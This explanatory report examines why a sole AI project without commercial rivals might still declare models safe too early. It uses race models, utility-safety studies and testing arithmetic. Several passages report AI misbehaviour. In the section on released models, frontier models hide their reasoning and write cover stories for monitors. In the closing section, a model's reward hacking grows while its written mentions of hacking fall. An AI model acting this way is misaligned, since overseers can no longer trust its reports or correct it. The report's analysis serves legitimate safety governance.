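# Pressures to declare AI models safe in a project without commercial competitors

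## What it means to declare a model safe in a project with no commercial rival

In artificial intelligence (AI), a declaration of safety is a decision by someone with authority that a model is safe enough for a specific next step, such as more training, use by the developer's own staff, use by an army or release to the public. The model is the trained system, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. Private companies now make nearly all these safety decisions about the most capable models, and they do so in competition with one another. Much of the worry about unsafe AI starts with this commercial racing, in which a company may cut tests short because it could otherwise lose customers, investors or staff to a rival that does not wait.

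One proposed remedy for commercial pressure is a sole project, meaning an AI project with no commercial rival in its own country or bloc. It may still have an adversary, meaning a foreign state whose own project its leaders fear. A sole project could not lose customers to a competitor by waiting, but its leaders could have other reasons to want a model declared safe: a foreign programme that seems to be ahead, a date that a president has announced, money already spent, a workforce that sees the project as its calling, or a director whose reputation depends on the result.

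### The steps at which someone must decide

A declaration that a model is safe must specify what it is safe for. In August 2026, the US company OpenAI slowed the release of a model named Astra because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few weeks later, the company said that it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's decision thus depended on who would use the model and for what. A declaration can also carry conditions. In August 2026, OpenAI's rival Anthropic said that its most capable models required no pause, provided that the company followed the safeguards in its own report.

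The earliest decision concerns training, because a model may be dangerous before anyone uses it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, argues that a sufficiently powerful model might copy its weights out of the developer's machines before training ends, or manipulate the people overseeing it, and that new abilities can surprise even the developers. Companies therefore test at intervals during training. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's rules in 2025 called for tests at each doubling of "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, while Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold one. The choice of interval is itself a safety decision, because a developer on the sixfold rule goes through about two and a half doublings between tests. Developers can also pause training,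 as OpenAI did with its most capable models in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

If a developer doesn't plan to release a model, the last safety declaration it makes is that the model is safe for internal use. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its employees made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Thieves could still steal the weights of such a model, and the developer's own staff could misuse it.

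Letting AI agents do research is a further step, because people no longer direct each action and the product of the work is the next model. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe in *Policy can still work on short timelines* as the point where AI can train a more powerful successor by itself. Some of the people they follow expect this as soon as the summer of 2027. A project that approves AI agents for research hands them part of the work that its later safety judgements will depend on.

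Military use raises the separate question of who is allowed to refuse. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, in a dispute with Anthropic, cut its use of the company's Claude models and labelled the firm a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) concluded that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another will probably step in. A sole project has no competitor to replace it, so its refusal would have more effect. But if the state runs the project, the person refusing may report to the customer asking for the model.

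Public release, if it happens, comes last and exposes the most people to the model. It also lets outsiders look for faults and publish them.

Events at the leading companies suggest that release may not be the big decision that public debate tends to treat it as. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two firms. These sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills reports that the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a cover story for the humans who monitor it. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at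 all.

The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no count of the employees who hold the view. But neither company disputed the substance in its reply. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

That remark matters more for a sole project than for either company. A company that never releases its best model gives up revenue and risks being overtaken by a rival, so it has to keep reconsidering release. A sole project doesn't have to sell anything. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental work), observes that a single project has no incentive to sell its most advanced systems just to keep up. It could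 keep them in-house for years. Its hardest safety declaration might then be the one that allows thousands of copies of a model to work on the project's own research, a decision few outsiders would know about.

### Premature declarations, honest errors and justified risks

A declaration is premature if the decision-maker, given the same evidence, would have waited had some pressure been absent. Pressure here means a penalty the decision-maker faces for waiting, or a reward they receive for approving, that is separate from the benefits and harms to the public of the step being approved.

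A little arithmetic makes the definition exact. Let B be the public gain from taking the step now instead of waiting, L the public loss if the model fails badly, and p the chance of such a failure as the evidence stands. A decision-maker who weighs only public consequences approves when B is greater than p × L. Now add a private reward r for saying yes. The same person approves when B + r is greater than p × L, and the premature declarations are those that fall in the gap:

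B < p × L < B + r

Suppose B is 10, L is 1,000 and r is 20. Without pressure, the decision-maker accepts a risk of failure of up to 1 per cent. Pressure raises that limit to 3 per cent. An approval at 2 per cent is premature, even though nothing goes wrong 49 times out of 50.

The outcome therefore shows very little about whether a declaration was justified. The project in this example would probably have a clean record, and its leaders might come to believe that their critics had been too timid. On these numbers, approving a model at a risk of half a per cent is justified, yet about one in 200 such approvals would still end in disaster. An honest error is a different case. The assessor, the person or body that judges the evidence, reads the tests fairly and gets a low figure, but the tests have missed a fault that better ones would have caught. More time might have helped, but the declaration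 was mistaken rather than premature if nobody had a private reason to hurry.

Fear of an adversary can fall under either B or r. If a delay really would give a foreign state a dangerous advantage, that is a public cost of waiting and belongs in B, and a project that moves faster because of it may be taking a justified risk. An official who moves faster to avoid looking weak is responding to r. In practice, the same official may do both and be unable to tell which motive decided the matter. People also have to estimate p from incomplete tests, and pressure can distort that estimate as well as the decision.

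No one can know what would have been decided without the pressure, so evidence that a declaration was premature has to come from how the decision was made. It is some evidence if the standard of proof dropped after a leader set a date, or if the assessor asked for a test and then approved the model without it.

### Forms that a sole project could take

A state-run project is the clearest example of one with no commercial rival. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a project in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control, and notes that this might not require formally nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept contracts for national defence and control the distribution of essential materials. The government might in effect ban large training runs elsewhere by taking over the supply of computing power. Whether the Act allows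 this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Such a project would have no investors or sales targets, but it would still face the adversary. It would also be more exposed than any company to pressure from elections, budget hearings and leaders who have promised results, and it might struggle to find an assessor who does not answer to the same government.

In a merged consortium, existing companies pool their staff and computing power under state control. All the pressures of the state-run form remain, and some rivalry may too. Forethought points out that teams within a single project could still race one another. If the member firms keep their shareholders and the state pays them as they reach milestones, there is also still some financial pressure.

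The remaining possibility is a firm that becomes the sole project after the others fail, sell up or withdraw. It may still face considerable commercial pressure, because it has lenders to repay, data centres to fill and investors who expect growth whether or not a competitor exists. But it no longer has to fear that customers it turns away will go to a rival. It faces less pressure from political deadlines, unless the government is its main buyer. The state is also better placed to assess this firm from outside than to assess a project it runs itself.

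In all of these forms, money already spent, a sense of mission and leaders' reputations still create pressure to declare a model safe, as does an adversary where there is one. Forethought adds that if a government merges its projects to beat China, the merger itself may make it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even though the merged project has a bigger lead over its nearest rival and can stop with less risk of being overtaken. A single project also leaves fewer outsiders with the technical skill or motive to expose its faults.

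*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with today's lightly regulated private development. It rates the risk of losing control of AI as high in both. It rates the risk of misuse by outsiders as low under a national project and high under private development, but the risk of war as higher under a national project. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour an international halt, not measurements. They do show that people who count commercial racing among the faults of the present system can still expect that ending it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control.

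### Where centralisation stands

As of December 2026, no frontier AI project was without commercial rivals. Several American companies compete at the frontier, and the US government has nationalised none of them. The government's Genesis Mission instead commits over $5 billion to using AI in scientific research across 278 projects, according to Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up in the autumn, coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others. It has neither a budget nor statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord with Trump on 29 September, but it carries no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. Talk of public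 ownership has come from the right as well as the left. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) attacked Trump's supporters for handing the federal government stakes in private companies. Such stakes would leave the companies competing with one another.

The best-known official proposal dates from November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* listed first among its key recommendations a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The programme would give the executive branch multiyear authority to sign contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that gets Defense Department orders filled first. The recommendation doesn't specify whether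 the companies would merge or keep competing for contracts, so it is not quite a call for a sole project. But a project founded on those terms would have racing as an explicit part of its purpose from the start.

The comparison has become common. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that the US energy secretary spoke in 2025 of "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy when the government needs time to deal with the threats.

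The debate over who should own AI companies intensified in 2026. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs. Many readers took this for a plan to rescue the companies with public money, so three days later Ackerman clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the state should seize them instead. Adam Thierer had argued against government control in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. Forethought tentatively thinks centralisation would probably do net harm because it concentrates power. The research organisation RAND would rather not commit yet, and Clark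 (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its advice as spending money now to keep the country's options open.

Most of this dispute is about who should hold the power that AI brings. But Ackerman also argues partly from safety, assuming that private owners cannot be trusted with something so dangerous. That assumption supports public ownership only if officials would be more willing to wait than executives are.

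## What the removal of commercial rivals changes in theory

The main theoretical reason to expect more patience from a sole project is that a developer with no competitors has less reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expresses this idea in a small mathematical model, in which a lone team takes every precaution. The paper suggests encouraging groups to merge as the best way to reduce the number of competitors. But if a team absorbs its domestic competitors and still faces a foreign one, the model gives a much smaller improvement, or none.

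### The race model

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the precautions the losing teams took.

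A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by going below s − D. Suppose it goes just below. It wins, and its AI works with a probability of almost s − D, so that is what the gamble is worth. If it holds back instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival. Undercutting therefore pays when

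s − D > (1 − e)s

and this simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can raise its safety to D/e before the rival gains by undercutting it, or to 1 if D exceeds e. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same limit.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the limit on the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the rival could win with a safety of just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. So the leader chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The model is useful for showing what raises or lowers safety, but these figures are not forecasts.

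The enmity in the formula is the rival's enmity toward the leader. A leader that would be happy for its rival to succeed still has to hurry if the rival can't accept the leader winning.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. A game with volunteers is very different from a national programme, but the result suggests that a project without commercial rivals might take its worst risks when its leaders think a foreign state is ahead.

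With only one team, there is nobody to undercut it. Its payoff is simply s, which is highest at s = 1. This makes the final merger far more valuable than the earlier ones. If every team has an enmity of 1, knows the others' strength and is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is 83 per cent with five teams and still 67 per cent with two. With one team it is zero. (Extra teams do not always add danger. If teams know only their own capability, and capability counts for much more than haste, a larger field can be safer, because only weak teams cut precautions and a weak team seldom wins.)

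### A domestic merger with a foreign rival still in the race

A foreign adversary rules out that final merger. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, though they note in a footnote that enmities could differ. The illustrative numbers below extend their model to two rivals with different enmities. The domestic rival is close behind the leader but has an enmity of only 0.4, while the foreign rival is further behind and has an enmity of 1. The leader has to avoid tempting either of them, so its safety is the smaller of the two values of D/e.

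| Situation | Lead over domestic rival | Lead over foreign rival | Leader's highest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a merger | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Merger, foreign lead unchanged | no rival | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Merger, foreign lead grows | no rival | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Merger, foreign lead shrinks | no rival | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Before the merger, the domestic rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Absorbing that rival raises safety only to 0.3, because the foreign rival then sets the limit. The risk of disaster falls from 75 to 70 per cent, a small gain for reorganising an entire industry. If the merger also widens the lead over the foreign rival to 0.5, safety doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If it provokes the foreign rival into narrowing the lead to 0.2, the leader ends up less safe than it was with two rivals. The merger does harm if that lead falls below 0.25, which means the project has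 lost more than a sixth of its original lead.

Much therefore depends on how a merger would affect the lead over foreign rivals, and Forethought gives reasons why it could grow or shrink. Pooling all Western computing power should speed up development and so widen the lead, but a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might respond by centralising its own work or by trying to obstruct the American effort, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and a stolen model could erase most of the lead at once. Forethought's tentative best guess is that racing between the United States and China would probably intensify.

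The leader also has to know how far ahead it is. A project acts on the lead it believes it has, and governments have misjudged leads before.

### The assumptions behind full safety

Even without a foreign rival, the lone team's perfect record depends on generous assumptions. The model assumes a team that acts as a single mind, cares as much about avoiding disaster as about success, and has no deadline and no members with careers to consider. Lower safety can only improve a team's chance of winning, and a lone team has already won. In the terms of the earlier inequality, the public gain from acting now (B) and the private reward for approving (r) are both zero, so no risk is worth taking.

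Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, assume that firms earn more as their technology advances, even without rivals, but that each advance carries some risk of a disaster that permanently ends all profits. A monopolist continues as long as the proportional gain in profits exceeds the added risk. For example, it would do another month's work if that raised all future profits by 2 per cent and carried a 1 per cent risk of ruin. It stops only when the two rates are equal. Two competing firms always take the technology at least this far, and often further, so a monopoly lowers the risk but does not remove it. A state might carry on for the same reason if it values the military power or prestige that a stronger model brings.

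Fudenberg and Koh also find that two rivals can stop together much more easily if each can see immediately when the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, it becomes self-enforcing for both to keep racing until disaster. A merger between companies in one country may therefore remove the rivals that could most easily stop together. These companies hire each other's staff and answer to the same courts, so they are probably easier to watch than a secret foreign programme.

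*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative case to calculate how much of the danger comes from competition rather than from developers' other reasons for haste. In this case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to 4.1 per cent.

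The racing labs go faster because each bears only part of the danger it creates and each wants the prize for arriving first. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and 69 per cent of the gap if that chance is 25 per cent. These shares depend on which cause Gan removes first, and averaged over both orders they fall to 65 and 44 per cent. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance from a published scenario and doesn't offer them as estimates.

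A sole project with no foreign rival would be close to Gan's common rule, since it would have no contest to win and would bear all of its own risk. But it could still be impatient, and Gan's result depends heavily on setting impatience very low, at 0.25 per cent a month. At the racing pace, one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083. A lone developer would refuse that delay only if each month of waiting reduced its payoff by more than about 8.3 per cent.

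An official would be that impatient if they cared only about a success achieved in office and expected, on average, to hold the post for one more year. Their chance of losing the post would be about one in twelve each month, or 8.3 per cent. On Gan's numbers, a project run by this official would go as fast as the three racing labs, even without a rival. Gan does not consider such a case, and real officials care about more than their own time in office. Still, the calculation shows roughly how strong political deadlines and career concerns would have to be to replace commercial racing completely, and pressure that strong is possible.

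Full concern for safety is a further assumption, because the developers in both of these recent models count only their own losses from a disaster. Gan says that harm outside the labs does not enter the calculation, so even the common rule may be too fast for everyone else. A government has a duty to its citizens that a private monopolist lacks, and this is probably the best argument in theory for putting a sole project under public control. The argument holds only if the officials who decide act on that duty, and the duty does little to protect people in other countries.

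Teams inside a merged project could still race one another. Suppose the domestic rival in the table survives as one of these teams, still 0.1 behind. Its enmity would have to fall from 0.4 to below one third before that team stopped being the tighter limit on safety. Armstrong and colleagues see joint projects as a way to reduce enmity. Shared pay and credit might well do that, but new reporting lines alone might not.

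### What competition does for safety

Competition can also make companies more careful, an effect the race model omits. Forethought lists several ways this could happen. Companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. They may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors. They may also build safer products, to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

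This last condition is demanding. A customer can notice a chatbot that gives bad advice, but can hardly judge whether an unreleased model is deceiving the staff who oversee it. Competition for customers therefore mostly improves the kinds of safety that customers can see. Competitors' researchers could find less visible problems, but a sole project would lose most of their scrutiny. It could try to replace that scrutiny, for example with rival laboratories that check each other's work, but Forethought warns that such checks would depend on policy instead of competitive survival, and so would be easier to abandon.

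Forethought points out that a sole project should also be compared with companies under good regulation, since governments can restrain racing without merging companies. In Gan's model, a common rule on the share of computing power used for research slows all the labs, while a promise by one lab to slow down achieves much less. Forethought concludes that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but maybe not by much.

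### Evidence from reactors, power plants and water utilities

In older industries, researchers can check whether organisations sheltered from competition take more care. From the late 1990s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent producers, which had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. To remove industry-wide trends, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at those that were not, and found that safety improved after the sales.

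In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that after reactors were transferred from utilities to competitive owners, they had fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and less exposure of workers to radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Output rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt hours a year, so the reactors did not become safer by running less. Hausman's explanation is that a competitive owner loses a lot of profit in a shutdown, while a utility whose prices cover its costs loses less.

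Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, disputed the size of the effect. After correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods of such studies, they found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their objections in *Comment*. Neither side found that competition made these reactors more dangerous, though it may not have made them safer.

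The American experience may not apply in other countries. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) studied the reliability of nearly all the world's nuclear plants, which is related to safety but not the same thing. Opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, and with modest gains or none elsewhere. France's national monopoly had once outperformed the American industry, which researchers attributed partly to standard designs and the ease of sharing lessons between plants. Between 2009 and 2018, however, French reactors were available 73 per cent of the time and American ones 92 per cent.

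None of this evidence tests the effect of racing, because a reactor's owner gains nothing from finishing first. The commercial pressure is to keep costs down and the plant running. Hausman also notes that the most important risk, that of a catastrophe, cannot be measured directly, and that the result depends on a strong regulator that can shut a plant. A sole state project might have no such regulator, and its leaders would lose no revenue while their model was switched off.

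The evidence on public ownership is less favorable to a state project. Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private operators that do the same work under the same American environmental laws. They used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 for the Clean Air Act, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013 for the Safe Drinking Water Act. Their models controlled for factors such as earlier violations, local incomes, state and year.

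Public power plants and hospitals were about 9 per cent more likely than private ones to break the air rules, and about 20 per cent more likely to be on the list of high-priority violators. Each gap was only about one percentage point in absolute terms. In a wider air analysis covering all types of large facility, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Public water utilities had about 14 per cent more health violations and 29 per cent more monitoring violations, such as missed tests and late reports. Konisky and Teodoro think the monitoring figure may better reflect management, because a utility can't always control the quality of its source water. Monitoring is also the closest parallel to an AI project's duties of testing and disclosure.

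Regulators were also about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that broke the air rules than a private one. For other sanctions under the two laws, the differences were small and not statistically significant.

These are mostly local bodies breaking long-established rules, with an outside regulator recording the violations. The study offers no direct evidence on how a national leadership would judge a new and poorly understood model. Public operators may also have harder jobs, since some must serve people whom private operators turn away. The reasons Konisky and Teodoro give for the gap seem more likely to apply to an AI project. Public managers have to find political support for the money that compliance costs, and their regulator can hardly threaten to close them, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could not put the US Navy out of business.

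Public bodies can also ask politicians to change the rules. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court decisions, then won an exemption from Congress. A national AI project in a race with a foreign power would probably get an exemption more easily than the Authority did.

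## How pressure turns an uncertain result into a declaration of safety

An exemption from Congress is public, but a project can also declare a model safe too early without changing any law. Test results on a new model leave room for judgement, and the person judging them may have something to lose by waiting.

The inequality given earlier treats waiting as if it removed the risk completely. In practice, a month's delay buys a month of further testing and repair, which lowers the risk a little, and then the same decision comes round again. Waiting another month pays if

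fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > benefit of going ahead a month sooner

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, going ahead brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and another month's work would cut the risk from 5 to 4.8 per cent. Waiting a month prevents an expected 2 units of harm (0.002 × 1,000) and forgoes 1 unit of benefit, so the project should wait. Now suppose the decision-maker is under pressure, perhaps because a minister keeps asking why the project has delivered nothing, and personally loses 2 units for each month of delay. To that person, waiting loses 3 units and gains 2, so they approve the model even though neither it nor the evidence has changed.

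A modest monthly pressure can bring approval forward by many months. Suppose each month's work removes 4 per cent of the remaining risk, so that a risk of 5 per cent falls to 4.8 per cent after one month. Without pressure, a project starting at 5 per cent waits 17 months, until the risk is down to 2.5 per cent and another month would remove only 0.1 percentage points. With the pressure, waiting stops being worthwhile at 7.5 per cent, so a decision-maker who faces a risk of 5 per cent approves at once.

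The expected loss to the public is then 50, compared with 42 if the project had waited (25 from the remaining risk and 17 from the delay). The decision-maker avoids 34 in personal losses.

### Good reasons for haste

The benefit of going ahead sooner could be far larger than 1. If a model could cure diseases, some people would die during a delay who would otherwise have lived, and their deaths are a public harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), who also co-wrote the race model, makes this case at length in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

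In the simplest version, the average person alive today has 40 years left. Success would lower death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching now carries a risk x of killing everyone, average life expectancy after launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which exceeds 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33 per cent if success added only 20 years to each life.

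That version considers only launching now or never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the rule is similar to the monthly one above. Each year of delay leads to the deaths of about 2.5 per cent of the population, and each year of safety work removes some fraction of the risk. If the work removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, Bostrom's formula favours launching once the risk is below about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, that takes about nine years. If the work instead halves the risk every year, the limit drops to about 3 per cent and the wait to about four years. Faster progress on safety therefore makes it worth waiting for a much safer system, which still arrives sooner.

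Critics have mostly attacked the premises. The calculation counts only people who are already alive, so losing every future generation doesn't make extinction any worse. It also uses averages, and many people would refuse a gamble that lengthens their life on average but will probably kill them. Bostrom's later models include some aversion to risk, which lengthens the waits without changing the overall pattern. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculations assume away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would cite them anyway as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom replied that the paper isolates one element of a fuller moral view and isn't the view Bostrom would endorse overall. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring rushing, and calls that position abhorrent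 in present circumstances.

Bostrom's paper gives little support for a hasty declaration, even to someone who accepts all its premises. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks and months after a capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of its predecessors. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then often pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. A project makes its most important declarations during that period. An official who cites the daily death toll to skip the last few months of testing is using the paper's argument to justify the opposite of what it recommends.

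This argument can also conceal private interests. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier ones. By Bostrom's formula, if safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk a year, the population as a whole should launch at a risk of about 19 per cent, but a leader with ten years left to live who cared only about living longer would launch at 48 per cent. The lives that earlier AI could save are a public benefit, but the extra weight that an elderly leader gives to their own life is pressure, even if the leader talks only about other people's lives.

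### Lower thresholds, narrower tests and a shifted burden of proof

This report has so far assumed that the decision-maker knows the risk. When people have to estimate it, pressure can also affect what they test and how they interpret the results. A project can then approve an unsafe model by accepting more risk, testing less, requiring doubters to prove it is unsafe, or repeating a test until the model passes.

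Accepting more risk is the easiest of these to see, if the project wrote down its limit beforehand. In the example above, the pressure raises the acceptable risk from 2.5 to 7.5 per cent. Such a change is most suspicious when it follows a bad result, but it can have an innocent explanation. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) describes a related model by McClellan in which a regulator does best by relaxing its standard when the evidence turns unfavourable, because otherwise the applicant, who pays for the research, would give up on a product that might still be good. This reason applies much less to a state that pays for the tests itself.

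Assessors can narrow their tests without changing the official standard. Suppose a model has a fault that shows up in only one of ten kinds of use, and nobody knows which. Assessors who test all ten will find it. If they skip four to save time, they have a 40 per cent chance of missing it, and if they do miss it, they can still truthfully report that the model passed every test they ran. To notice the gap, an outsider would have to know which tests the assessors left out, and the people most likely to know that work for the project.

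The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the agreed limit for a risk is 1 per cent, and tests show only that the risk is between 0.5 and 5 per cent. The model has to wait if its developers must show that the risk is below the limit, but it passes on the same results if doubters must show that the risk is above it. The decision can therefore change without anyone misreading the evidence. In a new field, where most results are inconclusive, the burden of proof may settle more cases than the limit does.

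American drug regulation shifted the burden the other way. In the early twentieth century, companies could largely decide for themselves when to sell a drug. As Henry and Ottaviani recount, Congress required them to submit safety data before marketing in 1938, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine containing a toxic solvent, killed about 106 people. Congress gave the regulator more control over testing in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects in Europe and Canada. Both changes followed disasters that the public could see and trace to a product. If a project mostly uses its models in secret, Congress might never have such a clear reason to act.

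### Testing again until the model passes

Retesting is probably the hardest of these routes to recognise because it looks like diligence. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of safe models but also 20 per cent of unsafe ones, and the assessors initially think there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is unsafe. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are unsafe and 60 of those pass, along with 665 of the 700 safe ones. A model that passes therefore has a 60 in 725 chance of being unsafe, or about 8 per cent.

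Now suppose the project can test each model up to five times and stops at the first pass. If the tests are independent, an unsafe model has a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) of failing all five, so it passes 67 per cent of the time. About 202 unsafe models now pass, along with nearly all the safe ones, and the chance that a passed model is unsafe rises to about 22 per cent.

| Rule for passing | Unsafe models that pass | Safe models that pass | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
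|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 95% | 8% |
| At least one pass in five tries | 67% | almost 100% | 22% |
| Five passes out of five | 0.03% | 77% | 0.02% |

The last row shows that repeating a test can also make an assessment much stricter. If a model must pass all five times, almost no unsafe models get through, but the project also rejects nearly a quarter of the safe ones. A project under pressure would be tempted to run the test five times and apply the looser rule.

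The damage comes from leaving out the failures. An assessor who knows that a model failed once and then passed should put the chance that it is unsafe at 59 per cent, about twice as high as before any testing. After four failures and a pass, the figure is above 99.9 per cent. Henry and Ottaviani make a related point in a footnote. In their model, an applicant can keep its results private until it applies without changing the outcome, but only if the evaluator can see how long the research lasted. For AI, the equivalent would be a log of every test run, including the abandoned ones, held by someone other than the developers.

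Real tests are not fully independent. A model with a stable fault may fail in the same way every time, in which case repeating the test does little harm. Developers also usually change the model between tries, which is what testing is for if they repair the cause of the failure. But they can also train the model on the failed test, or on something very close to it, until the model does well there and nowhere else. Passing the test then means little, and the only way to find out whether the developers repaired the cause is to use a test they have not seen.

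The true false pass rate may also be higher than 20 per cent. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time, and the tests usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Testing still helps in that model because a run of failures delays the launch. Bostrom adds that decision-makers must be willing and able to change their plans in response to the results.

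### A warning sign that disappeared

A model can also learn to stop showing the signs that assessors look for. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In October 2026 Google disclosed that in one training run a penalty meant for shortcuts had accidentally also been applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

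Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. Yet features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

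If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones had risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have recorded an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

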